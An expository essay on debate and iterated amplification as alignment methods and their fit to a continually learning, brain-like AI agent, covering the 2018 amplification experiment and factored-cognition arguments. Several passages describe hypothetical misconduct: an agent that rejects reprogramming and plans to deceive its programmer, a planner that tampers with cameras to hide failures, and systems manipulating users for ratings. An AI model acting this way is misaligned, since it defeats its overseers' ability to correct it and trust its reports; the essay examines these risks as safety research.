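# Debate and iterated amplification for a single AI agent that learns throughout its life

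## Two training schemes and an agent that never stops learning

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 for training AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to judge directly. In debate, two AI players argue against each other before a judge. Iterated amplification trains a model on answers that a human works out with help from several copies of that model. The designers of both methods had in mind ordinary machine-learning models, which an engineer can copy, reset and retrain at will. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects the most powerful future systems to keep learning as they act instead, much as a person does over a career. Their skills would depend on everything that had happened to them. It is unclear how much of either method would still work for such systems.

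### Work that nobody can grade

A machine-learning system needs a signal of how well it is doing. A program can supply one for Go by counting the score, and a person can supply one for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs, or take in enough of the relevant data to judge an attempt at them. Economic policy could be judged by looking at growth several years later, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late.

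Developers often use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. User satisfaction is a common one. A system that optimizes hard enough for high ratings may learn to manipulate users as the best way to get them.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a human can contribute. Humans can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third kind of task, the answer may have flaws too subtle for a human to notice. A second AI system could point out these flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed and need further criticism, and so on without an obvious end.

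Debate turns that regress into a zero-sum game. Two AI players each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which the judge names a winner. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday, and one player proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point on which the argument ends, rather than consider every destination. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. If lying is harder, players who train against each other should settle on honest answers, because honest answers win.

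Iterated amplification builds a training signal for hard questions from answers to easier ones. A human breaks a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of the model, and combines their answers into one. The model is then trained to produce that combined answer directly. Alignment researchers call this step distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the output of a slower or larger system. Copies of the improved model can then help the human answer somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues expect the final model to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the human expert. For that to happen, it must be possible to split hard problems into small ones that a worker can handle without seeing the whole, an approach that researchers call factored cognition.

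### How a brain-like agent would work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a hypothetical AGI that uses the learning and planning methods of the human brain. It need not simulate neurons, copy a particular person's brain, or have human drives. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) classes it as a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Brain-like AGI has four main parts.

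The agent's world model is what it has learned about how things behave, which it uses to predict and plan. Nearly all of this knowledge is unlabelled. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes compares it to the thousands of hard-to-describe habits of judgement that a charismatic salesperson relies on. Philosophers and psychologists call this tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words.

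A planning process uses the world model to generate possible courses of action. A value function then estimates how much reward each would bring, and the agent keeps only the promising ones. The agent learns this value function from experience.

The reward function is different because the programmers write it. The agent's desires develop from the signal it produces. In people, Byrnes assigns this role mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He notes that if programmers set the reward to zero at every step, a reinforcement learner would keep producing random outputs forever.

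*The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), a chapter of Byrnes's online series on brain-like AGI, gives an example of the parts working together. An agent that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it. The world model predicts that it would then stop working on cancer, the value function gives the plan a low score, and the agent discards it. Next it considers tricking her into leaving it alone. That plan scores well, so the agent keeps it and starts working out the details. The agent favours deception because of what it has come to value and what it knows about the world, even though nobody wrote a rule in favour of deception.

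Byrnes thinks the safety profile of such an agent would be more like MuZero's than a language model's, though it would match neither exactly. MuZero is a program from the company DeepMind that learned board games and Atari video games by planning inside a model of the game that it had also learned. The comparison is based on where a system's competence comes from. A language model starts by learning to predict the next piece of human text, and its predictions then serve as its output, so it writes roughly what a person would have written. A brain-like agent gets only information from watching people, and it will act as they do if its own values favour doing so.

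In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitation, and he illustrates this with numbers he admits are made up. Suppose an untrained model has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of producing a certain difficult proof. The probability rises to 0.1 per cent after training on human text, 1 per cent after training on human ratings, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Text prediction then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten. The model still needs the last stage to be useful for the task, and Byrnes allows that his rule of thumb could fail if developers scale that stage up far enough, which would make language models somewhat more like the kind of system he worries about.

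### Learning from each step

A standard way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning. Each time the agent passes from one situation to the next, it corrects its estimate for the situation it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old situation and s′ the new one, V is the estimated value of a situation, and r is the reward the agent received between the two. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The error, in brackets, is what the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before.

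Suppose an agent running a small company has finished a prototype and values this situation at 2. It shows the prototype to a customer, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation it values at 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the reward plus the discounted new value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The error is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5, so the value of having a finished prototype rises to 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. The agent will now rate plans that lead to a prototype a little higher.

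The correction comes only after the agent has acted. Byrnes considers this harmless for most actions, since the agent can do better next time. He makes an exception for irreversible steps, such as editing its own reward function. He also makes one for things the agent deliberately never tries, as a person may avoid an addictive drug for fear of coming to want it.

Engineers could switch such updates off after training, roughly as they have done with language models, which they release with fixed weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned). A brain-like agent would keep changing its weights for as long as it ran. This would make it a persistent agent, meaning one whose skills depend on its whole history. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) reserves the phrase "real" continual learning for such systems and excludes language models that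 keep notes or have a very long memory for text. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a world expert. Some commenters replied that a language model might write explanations for itself and build on them, so that text could serve the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes answered that a model that lacks the concepts will not understand its own notes either.

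### Copying an agent and merging what its copies learn

Such an agent can be copied even though its single life history is important. It is software, so whoever holds its weights can duplicate them, along with everything it has learned up to that moment. Byrnes expects copying on a large scale. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he observes that eight billion people run on basically one brain design and that each of them works out a job for themselves. He expects copies of one AGI design to do the same.

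Copies of an agent that keeps learning do not stay alike. Suppose we fork the company-running agent just before it shows its prototype to the customer, making a copy that learns separately from then on. The fork visits a different customer, who turns it away. It receives no reward and ends up in a situation that it values at 0. Its estimate for a finished prototype falls from 2 to 1.8, while the original's rises to 2.35. After six months the two will differ in many such estimates, and each may have formed concepts that the other lacks.

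A large network spreads its knowledge over a vast number of weights, and two forks may come to use the same weights for different things, so averaging their weights may not combine what they have learned. Engineers do average networks that have drifted only slightly from a common starting point, but no established method combines what two agents have learned over months of separate work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel looks forward to billions of human-like intelligences that can copy themselves and merge all their learning, and he expects them within a decade or two. Until someone finds a way to do this merging, forks would have to explain what they know to each other, as colleagues do, and tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to explain.

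### A contested forecast

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and many researchers doubt that AI will develop in that direction. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He expects a different kind of system to reach superintelligence, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he is not confident in those dates. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he conceded that language models are more powerful than he would have guessed beforehand. Shapira suggested that they might absorb all the abilities of the human brain without a new paradigm. Models have improved a great deal since that conversation, which favours Shapira's view.

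Opinions differ on how soon language models will also learn during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of such learning a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve, and that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei thought the problem was easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. One obstacle is that simple ways of updating a model's weights after release often damage its existing abilities. If developers overcome this, some of the difficulties that a persistent agent raises for debate and amplification could arise without brain-like AGI.

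### What the two schemes take for granted

Amplification relies on interchangeable copies of the current model. The human sends each subquestion to an independent copy, and it does not matter which one. Debate also uses copies, because its players improve through self-play, in which a system practises against itself. If the copies keep learning while they spend half a year in different jobs, they are no longer interchangeable.

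Episodes are also supposed to be separate. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, though they allow for players that draw on earlier debates. A persistent agent would enter every debate with what it had learned about the judge and the opponent in all the previous ones.

Researchers often think of amplification as a series of rounds in which one frozen version of the model helps train the next. In the 2018 experiment, the model instead trained continuously towards a target that moved as it improved. Even there, it changed only by training on the answers produced by a human working with copies of the model, and it learned nothing from helping to produce them. Debate also confines learning to the training period, after which the players can give their answers without arguing for them. An agent that learns from everything it does would change in ways that neither procedure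 controls.

The last assumption is about how the system acquires its behaviour. In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the model learns to predict the team's answer, and a question-answering model like this gives an answer by predicting it. They also suggest using the team to define a reward. Debate uses reward from the start, based on the verdict. A brain-like agent has no direct route from prediction to action, so a reward would have to shape its whole character, whereas in a language model it mostly adjusts habits learned from human text. A verdict on what the players said would also be what Byrnes calls a behaviourist reward, one that depends only on outward behaviour and its effects, not on what the agent is thinking.

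Two questions matter most for such an agent. Does any part of its learning act as distillation, turning the slow joint work of a human and several helpers into a skill the agent has on its own? And could debate verdicts serve as its reward without teaching it to value winning more than being right?

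## The 2018 amplification experiment and what it assumes

In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small puzzles to find out whether a model can learn a task when it is given only a method for splitting the task up. A program could have computed all the answers, but the model never trained on them.

### The expert, the agent and the predictor

H is the human expert and X is the model in training. Amplifyᴴ(X) stands for the team of H and several copies of X. X starts by answering at random, so the team initially does no better than H alone, and X can only learn to copy the simple answers that H gives unaided. From then on, the team should always stay a little better than X, so that X can keep improving by learning from the team's answers.

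Asking a person to help with every training example would take far too long. Christiano and colleagues therefore added H′, a second model that learns to imitate the human, H. H′ needs much less data than X because it only has to choose subquestions and combine replies. Amplifyᴴ′(X) is Amplifyᴴ(X) with H′ in place of the human.

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question Q from a distribution D that the designers have chosen. H asks a subquestion Q₁ and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, A).
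2. H′ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. The system draws more questions from D. H′ answers them with help from X, and the system records each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, which means that it learns to produce A when given Q.

X keeps changing, so the replies H′ works with change too, and H′ must keep learning throughout. For the team's answers, the system used an average of X's weights over roughly the last thousand updates instead of its newest weights. In early trials, this seemed to make training more stable.

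### Finding the 63rd step of a permutation

In one puzzle, X sees a permutation σ of 64 items, a rule that sends each item to another item or to itself. σ(x) is where x goes in one step, and σᵏ(x) is where it ends up after k steps. The questions ask for σᵏ(x) with k between 2 and 63. H cannot see the permutation as a whole. It can look up a single step σ(x) and get the correct answer, but it has to ask X about anything longer. H splits the questions by halving:

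σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose that σ sends 4 to 19, 19 to 52, 52 to 7, 7 to 33, and 33 back to 4, and that the question is σ¹³(4). Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, H first asks a copy of X for σ⁶(4). If X has learned this, it replies 19. H asks another copy for σ⁶(19), gets 52, and looks up σ(52), which is 7. X then trains on the question σ¹³(4) and the answer 7. This pair doesn't include how H split 13 or the intermediate values 19 and 52.

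The longest question, σ⁶³(x), takes five halvings, from 63 to 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. Without training, the halving rule would save no work, because following it all the way down takes 63 look-ups, one for each application of σ. Distillation saves work because once X can answer directly for k = 31, the team needs only two replies from X and one look-up to answer for k = 63.

Errors can build up from one level to the next. The team usually needs two correct replies from X, so if X is right 99 per cent of the time for k = 2 or 3, the team will be right about 98 per cent of the time for k from 4 to 7. If X copied the team exactly at every level and its errors were independent, its accuracy would fall to 85 per cent for k from 32 to 63. In their runs, Christiano and colleagues found that the team was only slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below.

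H splits the other puzzles in different ways. The last column gives the number of times the system consulted H during training.

| Puzzle | Question for X | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where is x after k steps? | Two jumps of half the length, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
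| Wildcard search | What do the values matching this pattern add up to? | Put 0 and then 1 in the first blank, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label does this group of connected points carry? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the route, ask the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

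One step in the shortest-path puzzle does not break the question into smaller ones. To find the first point on the route from x to y, H asks a copy of X the same question. H gets a second candidate either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, H asks X how far each one is from y and returns the closer. This improves X's guess slightly, which is enough for training. According to Christiano and colleagues, a team of ten copies that did only 10 per cent better than one copy would still give a useful training signal.

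### What it cost, and what the puzzles left out

X learned all five puzzles. Christiano and colleagues also trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed modestly more training steps, but it consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle. X still trained on a very large number of answers, but H′ and the copies of X produced them, which reduced the expert's work.

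Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training alone. Answering a question took 3 to 10 calls to X and H′, and X then trained on the question and answer about ten times, so producing an answer took roughly as much computation as learning from it.

A short hand-written program played H instead of a person, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can split up real work, which is the hardest thing the method requires of them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They also expected realistic tasks to need many more examples of splitting, perhaps with a good language model as H′. The puzzles had definite answers, which made progress easy to measure, but the experiment therefore left out the tasks amplification is meant for, where nobody has an answer key.

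### Where the human's goals come in

The 2018 experiment used amplification without a reward function. What counts as a good answer depends on which subquestions the human asks and how they combine the replies. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X, the agent being trained, would learn the human's goals as it became competent, so that nobody would have to write them down first.

The 2018 paper's example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The human might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost leads to others, such as what cost to assign to disruption during construction and how to weigh spending now against spending in thirty years. Traffic data can't settle the last question, so the human answers it by judgement, and the answer affects the overall comparison. If D includes such questions, X also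 trains on them directly and can later help answer them.

The puzzles did not test this hope. They show that X can learn a goal from H's way of working alone, since nobody gave it the correct value of σ⁶³(x). But a person in H's place might make value judgements, change their mind, or prefer the more flattering of two replies, and H's program did none of these things. If the human tends to accept whichever plan reads best, X will learn to write plans that read well.

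After training, X answers alone, without splitting the question into parts. Christiano and colleagues intended this, because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than looking at it as a whole. Splitting generates the answers X learns from, but X can learn a different way of reaching them. This makes X faster, but it also hides the goals. The transcript of the transit decision would show how the human weighed present costs against future ones. In X, that judgement is spread across the network's weights, and a developer can only infer it from X's answers.

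### Running the four processes on a persistent agent

The first process needs copies of X that can answer a subquestion and then be deleted. Developers could get these from a persistent agent by forking it, giving the fork the subquestion, and deleting the fork afterwards. The copies do not have to run at the same time, so a single computer would be enough. This works well for short questions, but a fork that spends three weeks on a question will have learned far more than it can put into its reply. The developers must then either delete the fork and lose the rest of what it learned, or keep it and have two agents whose learning they cannot merge. This problem did not arise in the 2018 experiment, because X learned nothing from answering subquestions.

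The forks would also have interests of their own. Christiano and colleagues thought a team of copies would be easier to manage than a team of people, because each copy has been trained only to solve the problem in front of it and doesn't engage in office politics. But a persistent agent's desires come from everything it has been rewarded for, so a fork of an agent that runs a company may care a good deal about what H does with its answer.

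For the second process, H′ could be an ordinary network, since only X has to be the persistent agent, but keeping H′ up to date would be difficult. The 2018 models worked with a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, and as X improved, its replies became more accurate without taking on new meanings. Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to keep forming new ideas about its surroundings for as long as it runs, to the point where, as he puts it in *Foom & Doom 2*, it becomes a different AGI. H would have to learn those ideas before asking sensible questions about them, and an H′ trained on transcripts from a few months earlier would learn to handle replies that the agent no longer gives.

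The third process depends on control over D. For the permutation puzzle, the designers chose one of five ranges for k (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63) with equal probability, then chose a value within it. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, more than half of the questions would have fallen in the top range and only about 3 per cent in the bottom one, where the learning has to start. A persistent agent mostly gets the questions that come up in its work. Developers could give it practice sessions with a well-chosen D, but it would also learn during the rest of the day from customers, competitors and its own mistakes.

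The fourth process is the distillation step, where a brain-like agent differs most from the 2018 model. Studying the recorded pairs would teach the agent what the team says, but on Byrnes's account it would give the same answers only if it wanted to. It could instead learn from a reward based on the team's answers, as Christiano and colleagues expected many real applications to do. But the human's goals would then reach it as a reward, and amplification would lose much of its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

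Repeated training can also strengthen unintended traits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each generation on text written by the previous one. When each generation started again from the original model, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents.

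However, traits grew reliably, in some runs until they reached an extreme, when the weights carried over from round to round and each round taught the model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth, but a persistent agent can't do that without losing what it has learned since. Roe and colleagues had no human between the generations, though, and a careful H might notice a trait and keep it out of the team's answers.

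### Amplification-style training in 2025 and 2026

Amplification is a scalable oversight method, one of several that aim to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. Amplification's basic loop, in which a model uses extra computation to produce a better answer and then learns to give that answer directly, has become common, but mostly without the human who splits the questions.

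Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced open language models trained with what the company calls Iterated Distillation and Amplification. Amplification here means using more computation, for example by reasoning at length, checking answers or sampling several. The model then learns to reach the same result with less reasoning. In *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the company reported that its largest model matched DeepSeek R1 0528, a leading open model of the time, with reasoning 60 per cent shorter. The training loop includes no person whose choice of subquestions could convey human values, though Deep Cogito calls the method an alignment strategy.

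*LoOPSD* (2026) instead makes the stronger version of the model by running some of the network's layers more than once. The ordinary network learns to match this stronger version and becomes the starting point for the next round. The process stops when no loop helps in tests on held-out data, or after a set number of rounds.

Some of the new methods do split problems up, but they use an answer key or a checking program to judge success. *LADDER* (2025) has a model generate progressively simpler variants of a hard integral and learn from those it solves. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), one model proposes several sets of subproblems, solves them, and receives a reward when the final answer matches a reference. These methods suit mathematics well but offer little help with the transit system, which has no reference answer.

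Other projects train the model on the collaborative steps that the 2018 method discarded. *AgentArk* (2026) teaches a single model to reproduce both the reasoning and the final answer of a team of AI agents. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded runs of a much larger one, so that it learns to pass parts of a long text to further language model calls. Keeping the steps makes the result easier to inspect. But the small model learned from a stronger model that already existed, whereas amplification is supposed to create its own stronger teacher.

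The evidence is mixed on how much a model can improve without such a teacher. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model more than doubled its performance on planning problems within five generations. Each generation trained on earlier plans that had passed a check, and simple plans became parts of longer ones, much as short jumps do in the permutation puzzle.

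*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) found a limit to self-training in a small programming language where a program could check every solution. The trained model did better than the original with a few attempts per problem, but with enough attempts the original overtook it in every run. Training had apparently made the model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. This is a warning for any loop of this kind, but a weaker one for amplification itself, because combining subanswers is meant to reach solutions that a single copy would not find.

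*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to distillation for a persistent agent. The same language model acts as the teacher when its prompt contains a question and an expert's worked example, and as the student when its prompt contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each word towards the teacher's. On a test of using software tools, the model solved 42 per cent of problems without the examples and all of them with the examples, so the student had something to learn from the teacher.

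Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in turn: using tools, answering chemistry questions and reasoning about medical cases. It kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones. With ordinary training on the experts' answers, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next one began. They attribute the difference to the model training on its own answers, which keeps it close to what it has already learned.

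They also show that the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with this reward for each word:

r = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −1.4. A developer could replace the expert's example with an answer that a human worked out with several copies of the model. The method would then be a form of amplification for a model that keeps learning.

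A brain-like agent would need a further change, because it would learn from reading the example. A language model can read an example without altering its weights, so the same model can alternate between teacher and student. The brain-like agent's teacher would have to be a fork of the agent, made just before the lesson and deleted afterwards.

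## Can an expert's tacit skill be split into small questions?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, to explain how a team made up of copies of one clever worker could ever invent Hessian-free optimization. Each copy lasts a single day, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening.

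Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using both the slope of the error and the rate at which that slope changes. For a network with a million weights, the full table of those rates (the Hessian) would have a trillion entries, so the method never writes it out and computes only its effect along one direction at a time. Yudkowsky admitted that the example was already out of date. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone who doesn't understand calculus design with the method.

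A day is too short for a worker to learn the method, but if no worker understands it, the team resembles the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese writes Chinese replies by following a rule book. Yudkowsky thought such a team would be unsafe as well as unproductive. Amplification relies on human judgement at each step, and good people can't notice that a calculation serves a bad end if they carry out its steps without understanding it.

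### Spreading formal knowledge over many workers

Christiano had already posed a similar problem, which he called hard. In *Capability amplification* (2019, first published in 2016), he imagines workers who each have only a day, have never seen calculus, and must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. No worker has time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many of them, yet they would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

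Calculus itself worried him less. He argued that if people can state knowledge formally, a team can divide up the work of applying it. A worker who has learned to replace xⁿ with nxⁿ⁻¹ can differentiate one term of a long expression without knowing what a derivative is, so a thousand such workers can differentiate an expression with a thousand terms. On this view, an expert's intuition mainly saves time, since formal rules would lead to the same conclusions more slowly.

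This is a better explanation of how a team could use calculus than of how it could invent calculus. Michael Faraday described electricity and magnetism through pictures of lines of force, and most physicists could do little with them until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. One-day workers might manage with Maxwell's equations, but someone has to work out the equations first. To make such discoveries, Christiano suggested a search in which some workers propose a huge number of ideas and others test them.

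A real team would be far too slow working this way. Christiano replied that nobody has to run the whole team, because distillation lets a few copies of the model do the work of everyone further down. The imagined team can be very large and inefficient as long as the model can learn each new level of answers from the level below.

Search raises the safety worry again, because a search through enough candidates may find one that passes the test by exploiting a flaw in it. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could unintentionally run a harmful process, and that amplification works only if it adds ability without producing such a process. He hoped that workers could check an idea in small steps even when they could not discover it that way.

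### A skill that only its owner can run

Christiano credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, with a stronger argument against splitting. A person may have learned a task in a way that leaves the method only in the connections of their brain. The only way to use the method may then be to run that brain on the same inputs it received while learning, and short questions would never capture it.

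*Capability amplification* gives the argument a mathematical form. Let f be a function that assigns 0 or 1 at random to every possible string of 0s and 1s, and suppose one person's brain encodes f. The only way to find out the value of a string is to read it to this person, one digit per second, and hear the answer at the end. If the whole procedure lasts N seconds, the team can learn f only for strings of up to N digits. With a limit of one day, N is 86,400.

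Extra workers do not help, because the values of f for short strings carry no information about its values for longer ones. In the permutation puzzle of the 2018 experiment, by contrast, the team could combine two short jumps into a longer one.

Unlike random functions, real skills have regularities, and a patient team could discover some of those in an experienced negotiator's judgement. The argument proves that a skill could completely resist splitting, but not how many skills come close to that. Christiano also pointed out that the harm from losing f depends on what it contains. Losing random noise does no harm. A system that lacked the finer details of someone's values could still avoid obvious disasters, stay under human control and learn those details later. He was more worried about an f that holds information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions,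 because a system without it might lose out to a competitor that has it.

### Learning the skill again from data

When the argument came up again in 2018, Christiano answered that amplification does not need to keep this kind of knowledge. Its purpose is to find a good policy for handling data, which can then relearn the facts as the data comes in. Nobody expected amplification to produce facts about the world without contact with the world. He thought the important question was whether people who had never trained for the task could, with enough helpers, eventually work out what to do.

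Dai discussed a version of this answer in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it). He argued that an overseer who learns only in small chunks will be too literal, with no common-sense grasp of language and little independent judgement about what a user needs. Using translation as his example, Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the system learned to make good use of outside information, including human expertise. He suggested it could store the results in an internal state as rich as any an ordinary learner would acquire.

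After two years in the job, the company-running agent has learned which customers pay late, when a supplier's promise can't be trusted, and how an engineer sounds when a project is in trouble. Under Christiano's answer, the developers would drop this world model and instead give the amplified system the firm's emails, invoices and contracts, along with a good policy for learning from them.

Those records contain only what people wrote down, and they cover only the choices the agent made. They don't show how a customer would have reacted to an offer the agent never sent. The new system would have to spend months dealing with customers to find out, and the market would keep changing in the meantime. Relearning would work best for subjects such as tax law, where the relevant knowledge is already in documents.

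If the relearning succeeds, the new system has an internal state about as rich as the old agent's world model and probably about as hard to read. The developers do gain influence over how that state forms, because the human helped to shape the policy for updating it. In a persistent agent, by contrast, errors in predicted reward change the value function, and no human reviews each change. Christiano's answer therefore replaces the persistent agent with a different kind of learner. That is a reasonable plan if the replacement can compete, but he conceded that it might not.

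A fork of the two-year-old agent starts with everything the agent has taken in, so it can use the skill without relearning it and answer a new question in a minute. In terms of f, it has already received the first 86,400 digits and needs only the next one. A human could build a team from such forks despite Dai's argument, but could not see how they reach their answers.

### Work that does not compress

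A skilled worker who takes over a half-finished job also needs to know what has happened so far. In one of Christiano's online discussions, a commenter argued that creative work often has "wide state". A search for a good design, for example, depends on the current design, the ones already tried, and earlier judgements about which directions looked promising. Sometimes this information is compact. The simplex algorithm, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of linear constraints, keeps everything in one table, so a new worker could do the next step from the table alone. The commenter doubted that such a table exists for important scientific problems.

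If each worker has five days and needs one of them to read up on the project, the team spends 80 per cent of its time on new work. If catching up takes four days, the share falls to 20 per cent, and if it takes five, the project stops. Hiring more people does not change this, since each of them has to read the notes, which tend to grow as the project goes on.

Christiano replied that the state does not have to fit inside one worker. A team could spread it across many workers, and a worker who needed a result from another part of the problem could have that part worked out again from the beginning. He asked for examples of scientific understanding that short-lived workers could not hold collectively.

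*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents a theorem about the penalty for handing work from one AI agent to another in a team. It assumes that each step depends on earlier ones, that an agent hands over only a summary of what it knows, and that the next agent must reconstruct enough of the rest to continue. Under these assumptions, every handover carries some penalty and is worthwhile only if the new agent has observations or abilities that the last one lacked. In the paper's example of fixing a software bug, someone has to interpret the failed test, find the cause and write the repair, and splitting these steps among three equally able agents only adds work. The result depends on its assumptions, and the penalty is small when the summary captures everything relevant, as the simplex table does.

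In 2021, Steven Byrnes made a similar case from experience. He accepted that ten engineers can design a more complex device than any one of them could alone. But in the teams he had worked in, people had to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task overlapped heavily. He predicted that the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

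In his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the end users needed. He wasn't the best person at any of these tasks, but he did them all because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once someone realised that the team had not quite understood the requirements. A worker who sees only the laser question or only the chip question can't find such solutions. Byrnes granted that supporters of factored cognition know all this and claim only that the approach is worth trying.

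His account is one engineer's testimony about people, who learn slowly and explain things through speech. Forks of a persistent agent would all start with the same understanding, because each has the whole world model. They could divide up a design and still notice when the solution to a laser problem is an algorithm. But this would no longer be factored cognition in the strict sense, since every worker would know the whole project. The human who splits the questions might be the only member of the team without that knowledge.

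### Rebuilding a skill, drawing it out and checking its results

Arguments about factored cognition often treat three different tasks as one. Yudkowsky's challenge is about rebuilding a skill using workers who neither have it nor know anyone who does. Developers of a persistent agent would mostly face a second task, which is using questions to draw out a skill the agent already has. They might also settle for a third, which is checking the agent's answers without learning how it found them.

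*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) explains why knowledge can be hard to draw out even when it is certainly there. The example is a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with her words. To predict well, the model may represent her thoughts in detail, but that doesn't enable it to answer "What is Alice thinking?" Its developers could only ask what she would say in various situations and draw their own conclusions about her thoughts.

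The same approach would reveal some of the company-running agent's tacit skill. Developers could fork the agent and ask one fork whether a certain customer would accept a price of £900, then ask another about £950, and so on through hundreds of prices and customers. The answers might reveal a pattern that the agent could not put into words. Small questions work well here if someone knows which cases to ask about. But the agent may treat a customer as important because of a combination of circumstances that no human has a name for, and nobody would think to vary those circumstances in the questions.

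An agent may also be able to answer a question truthfully but not do so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that plans by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. Some of its plans might tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The prediction model would contain the information that the cameras had been altered, but a human who looked only at the predicted pictures would not know. The problem could be worse for a persistent agent, because it may care what the human does with an honest answer.

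In *Capability amplification*, Christiano suspected that checking has a smaller advantage over the other two tasks than it seems to. A judge can recognise a good bridge design without being able to produce one, but a team that could reliably evaluate an expert's argument would be most of the way to constructing such arguments, because it could propose many and keep the ones that passed. Checking can also fail where rebuilding does. With Dai's function, nobody can verify a claimed value of f for a long string without consulting the person whose brain encodes f.

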